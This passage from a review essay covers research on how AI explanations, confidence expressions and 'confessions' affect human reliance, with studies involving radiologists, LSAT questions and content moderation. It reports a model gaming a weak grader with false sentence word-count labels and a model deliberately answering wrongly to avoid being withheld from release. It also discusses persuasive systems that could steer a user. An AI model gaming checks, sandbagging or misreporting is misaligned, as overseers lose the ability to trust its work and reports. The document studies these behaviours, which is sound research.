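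The trained model hedged more when it was unsure, and gave more detail and sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, gave its confidence as 100% and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this tone annoying.

Training for correctness alone had a much smaller effect. The chance that the listener found a random right response more acceptable than a random wrong one was 54% before training, 58% after training for correctness and 74% after training with the listener. Some of the benefit carried over to questions about common misconceptions, where the share of responses that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%.

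Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, the listener in LACIE doesn't check anything or learn from its mistakes. People benefit because the model's tone reflects its estimate of its own reliability. If that estimate is high for a false claim, the model will sound confident, and people will have no more reason to doubt the claim than before. They also can't tell from the tone whether the developer trained the model this way, and a system trained to persuade could sound equally confident about every plan it offered the saver.

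*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also trains models to express their confidence. In its human study, annotators saw each question with a description of the user and three responses from each of two differently trained models. This design is better for comparing how the models express uncertainty than for counting how many wrong answers people accept.

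## Explanations designed for honesty or for better decisions

A model trained to write solutions that are easy to check still earns its reward by convincing a verifier. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second text, called a confession, after each answer. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, not on whether anyone accepted the answer.

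### How a confession works

After answering, the model is prompted to write a confession, a report on that answer. In it, the model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list of instructions is complete, the assessments are accurate and all the uncertainties are included.

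This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a system that ignored when the saver needs her money keeps its reward for the plan and earns another for admitting the flaw. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence. In Google's accidental training run, by contrast, a penalty on written reasoning taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

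In one test, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length, because this fooled the weak model grading the answers. In its confession, the model that wrote the letter reported that it had not kept to the word counts.

### Grading honesty without knowing the truth

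The reward model that grades confessions has no reference answers to check them against, so a false confession could get a high grade, just as a bad answer could. OpenAI tested this by having the same weak judge grade both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, they disclosed nearly all of the model's violations.

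Barak and colleagues think the model learned to be honest because honesty was the easiest way to earn the reward. Honesty earns more reward if the judge is more likely to accept an honest admission than a false report of good behaviour. A judge that accepts half of all false reports therefore still encourages honesty, provided it accepts more than half of honest admissions. An admission is also easy to verify, because the judge only has to check the fault the model points out, whereas to expose a false report it has to find the fault itself.

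This argument is weaker when nobody can detect a false report. Then l is close to 1, and the model gains little or nothing by admitting the fault. Even a judge that is bad at counting can confirm that a particular sentence is too short, but it can't as easily confirm that a fund's loans are unsound.

On average, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a percentage of all responses, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. If so, and if the model broke an instruction in half of its responses, it failed to admit about 9% of its violations.

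Most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its own mistake. A confession can therefore reveal only the faults that the system detects. If the saver's system mistakenly classifies the fund's loans as sound, its confession won't reveal the problem.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to admit outright that it had failed and less likely to say it was unsure. The trend reversed in one test, where the model learned that a score above 50% would stop its developers from releasing it and deliberately answered questions wrongly. It often confessed to the wrong answers but not to its reason for giving them, which someone deciding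 whether to trust the system would need to know.

The model also confesses only to what it is asked to report. In many tests, a monitoring model that read the confessions did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning. But some of these tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, and a list of broken instructions may not cover that.

Other models graded the confessions in all of this work. Neither OpenAI post reports an experiment in which people used confessions to decide whether to accept an action, so we don't know whether confessions help people tell good actions from bad ones. OpenAI intends them mainly for developers who monitor models.

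Other researchers have tried to separate the honest reporter from the model that answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter in an adapter, a small add-on that is switched off while the model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same model that writes them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tests reporting adapters on models with planted habits, such as switching into French. The new adapter's hit rate averaged 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method. The earlier method always caught one French habit but never caught a very similar one.

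A fluent first-person report may still contain little self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself, which also understated harmful behaviour. The models were forecasting, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's results on answers that a model has just given. But it is a reason for caution if the saver asks her system whether it tends to leave out bad news.

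### Which explanations helped radiologists

An explanation is useful only if it improves the reader's decisions, so researchers can look for useful ones by testing several formats and counting mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues did this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments, and typed their diagnoses freely instead of choosing from a list.

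A control group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw a different kind of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with reasons), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 produced each kind of advice separately, so its accuracy differed between kinds. The table gives a range where the rate depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

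| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Radiologists who saw this reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis alone (p = 0.040). All four groups were less accurate than GPT-4 on its own.

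Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. That may be true compared with the differential diagnosis, but there is little sign of it compared with the diagnosis alone, since both groups followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. The group shown step-by-step reasoning did better than the group shown only the diagnosis largely because GPT-4 was right more often and they followed its correct advice slightly more. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). If they had checked the reasoning closely, the flaws should have made some of them doubt the diagnosis.

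The researchers tried to remove the effect of GPT-4's varying accuracy by keeping only cases where it was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats. On these, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but judging by the percentages, only eight cases were left. A separate analysis of all the cases adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did best. It may well be the best of these formats, but the evidence is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests.

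The differential diagnosis did surprisingly badly, given that it is meant to keep doctors' minds open. One example shows why it might fail. A 59-year-old woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and cancer had spread through her body. She had melanoma of the eye, which wasn't among GPT-4's five suggestions. GPT-4 gave only supporting evidence for its first choice and explained why each of the others was less likely. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

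Explanations did help people catch errors in an experiment with written logic questions from the American law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing questions so that 60% of the answers were right:

| | Answer alone | Answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
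| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Few explanations in other experiments have improved both of the first two figures, and this group also did better than the AI alone, though each group had only 20 people. In a study of visual puzzles with 27 people, explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy stayed at about 49%. One possible reason for the difference is that readers can compare an argument with the text of a logic question line by line, but it's harder to compare a verbal explanation with an abstract pattern.

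### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence.

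Most AI advisers behave like Bluster. Miller calls their explanations persuasive, even if every statement in them is true, because they give reasons for the recommended option and against the others. GPT-4's list fits this description even though it contains five different diagnoses.

Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, may narrow the options but doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses an option to consider, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. In Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the system reduces seven possible conditions to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, learns that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

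The saver could examine the lending fund, her savings account and the government bond in the same way. This would give her the alternatives and contrary evidence that Christiano thought a good explanation needed, and make her less likely to focus on the fund just because the system named it first.

Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about.

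Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested an early version with 302 people, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly each feature of a house, x, supports a price band, h, with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. A positive value supports the price band and a negative value counts against it. One group saw the AI's predicted price band and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence about all three bands, also without the prediction. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

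| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Discernment | 8 points | 5 points | 22 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Their discernment improved only when they could also compare the evidence for different price bands. But that evidence could mislead them. For one expensive house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who explained their choice after seeing the evidence for all three bands chose medium.

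*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement from evaluative AI. Participants didn't engage much with the evidence, the problem Miller had anticipated.

### A larger test of evaluative AI

The strongest recent evidence comes from Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They showed 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to choose the law each illegal post broke. One group had no AI, another saw a single suggested law with a short justification, and a third could read arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected.

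The AI's help was correct for one illegal post and wrong for the other. When it was wrong, the AI suggested an incorrect law to the second group and gave the third group stronger arguments for that same law than for the other laws.

| Chose the correct law | Suggested law with reasons | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI help correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI help wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

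When the help was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides did 28 points better. When it was correct, they did 4.7 points worse, which wasn't statistically significant, though the drop could still be real. At these rates, arguments on both sides lead to more correct choices if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. Arguments on both sides also took longer to use, with a median of 3 minutes 56 seconds compared with 3 minutes 24 seconds when the help was correct.

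The benefit was largest when the wrong law was plausible, such as incitement for a post that was hate speech. This is encouraging because plausible mistakes are the hardest to notice.

People also had to choose what the platform should do about each post. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that classifying posts more accurately led people to choose milder actions. Their written reasons were no better.

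The third group received no suggestion and also saw more arguments, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI, so the study doesn't show whether either group did better than people working alone. They also excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence on whether seeing both sides leads to more false alarms.

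Another difficulty is that an AI system could try to steer the saver towards the fund by listing four strong points for it and one trivial point against it. The researchers did slant the arguments towards a wrong answer, but they didn't train a system to find the slant that misled people most. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose having models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the options, which might make a one-sided list harder to produce. They haven't tested this with users.

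### When honesty and usefulness conflict

Confessions and evaluative AI address different causes of over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that make people consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Evaluative AI is the first kind, while a confession is closer to the second because it reveals what the system did wrong.

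An explanation can be useful without being an honest account of the AI's reasoning. Sekwenz and colleagues decided in advance which law the arguments would favour, so the arguments didn't report how any system had reached its view, but they still helped people choose correctly. The step-by-step reasoning that radiologists read may not have been GPT-4's real reasoning either. In the published example, GPT-4 gave its diagnosis before its reasons. One reason appeared under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description included no test result and mentioned only that doctors had removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue.

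*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its decision. This may do little harm if the reader is deciding only one case and can check the evidence. It matters more if she uses the explanation to predict how the system will behave next time. For example, a saver who wrongly believes that the system always considers when she will need her money may not mention the date when she asks about her pension.

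An honest report can also be hard to use. A confession might cover dozens of instructions, and the saver may not know which failures should change her decision. A developer could have a second system read the full confession and pass on only the points that matter to the saver. But somebody would have to decide what to leave out, and if the developer trained the second system on savers' approval, it could learn to omit the most important warning.

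None of these experiments compared persuasive, honest and useful explanations of the same actions. Marusich and colleagues came closest by giving people neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of the same predictions, but nobody had selected the neutral version for honesty or for its effect on decisions. Danry and colleagues compared honest explanations of headlines with deceptive ones, but the two kinds supported opposite verdicts. Sekwenz and colleagues compared a one-sided recommendation with arguments designed to help people decide, and both favoured the same wrong law. Their experiment is therefore the closest to a direct comparison of persuasion and usefulness, although no version was designed for honesty and nobody had trained the recommendation to persuade.
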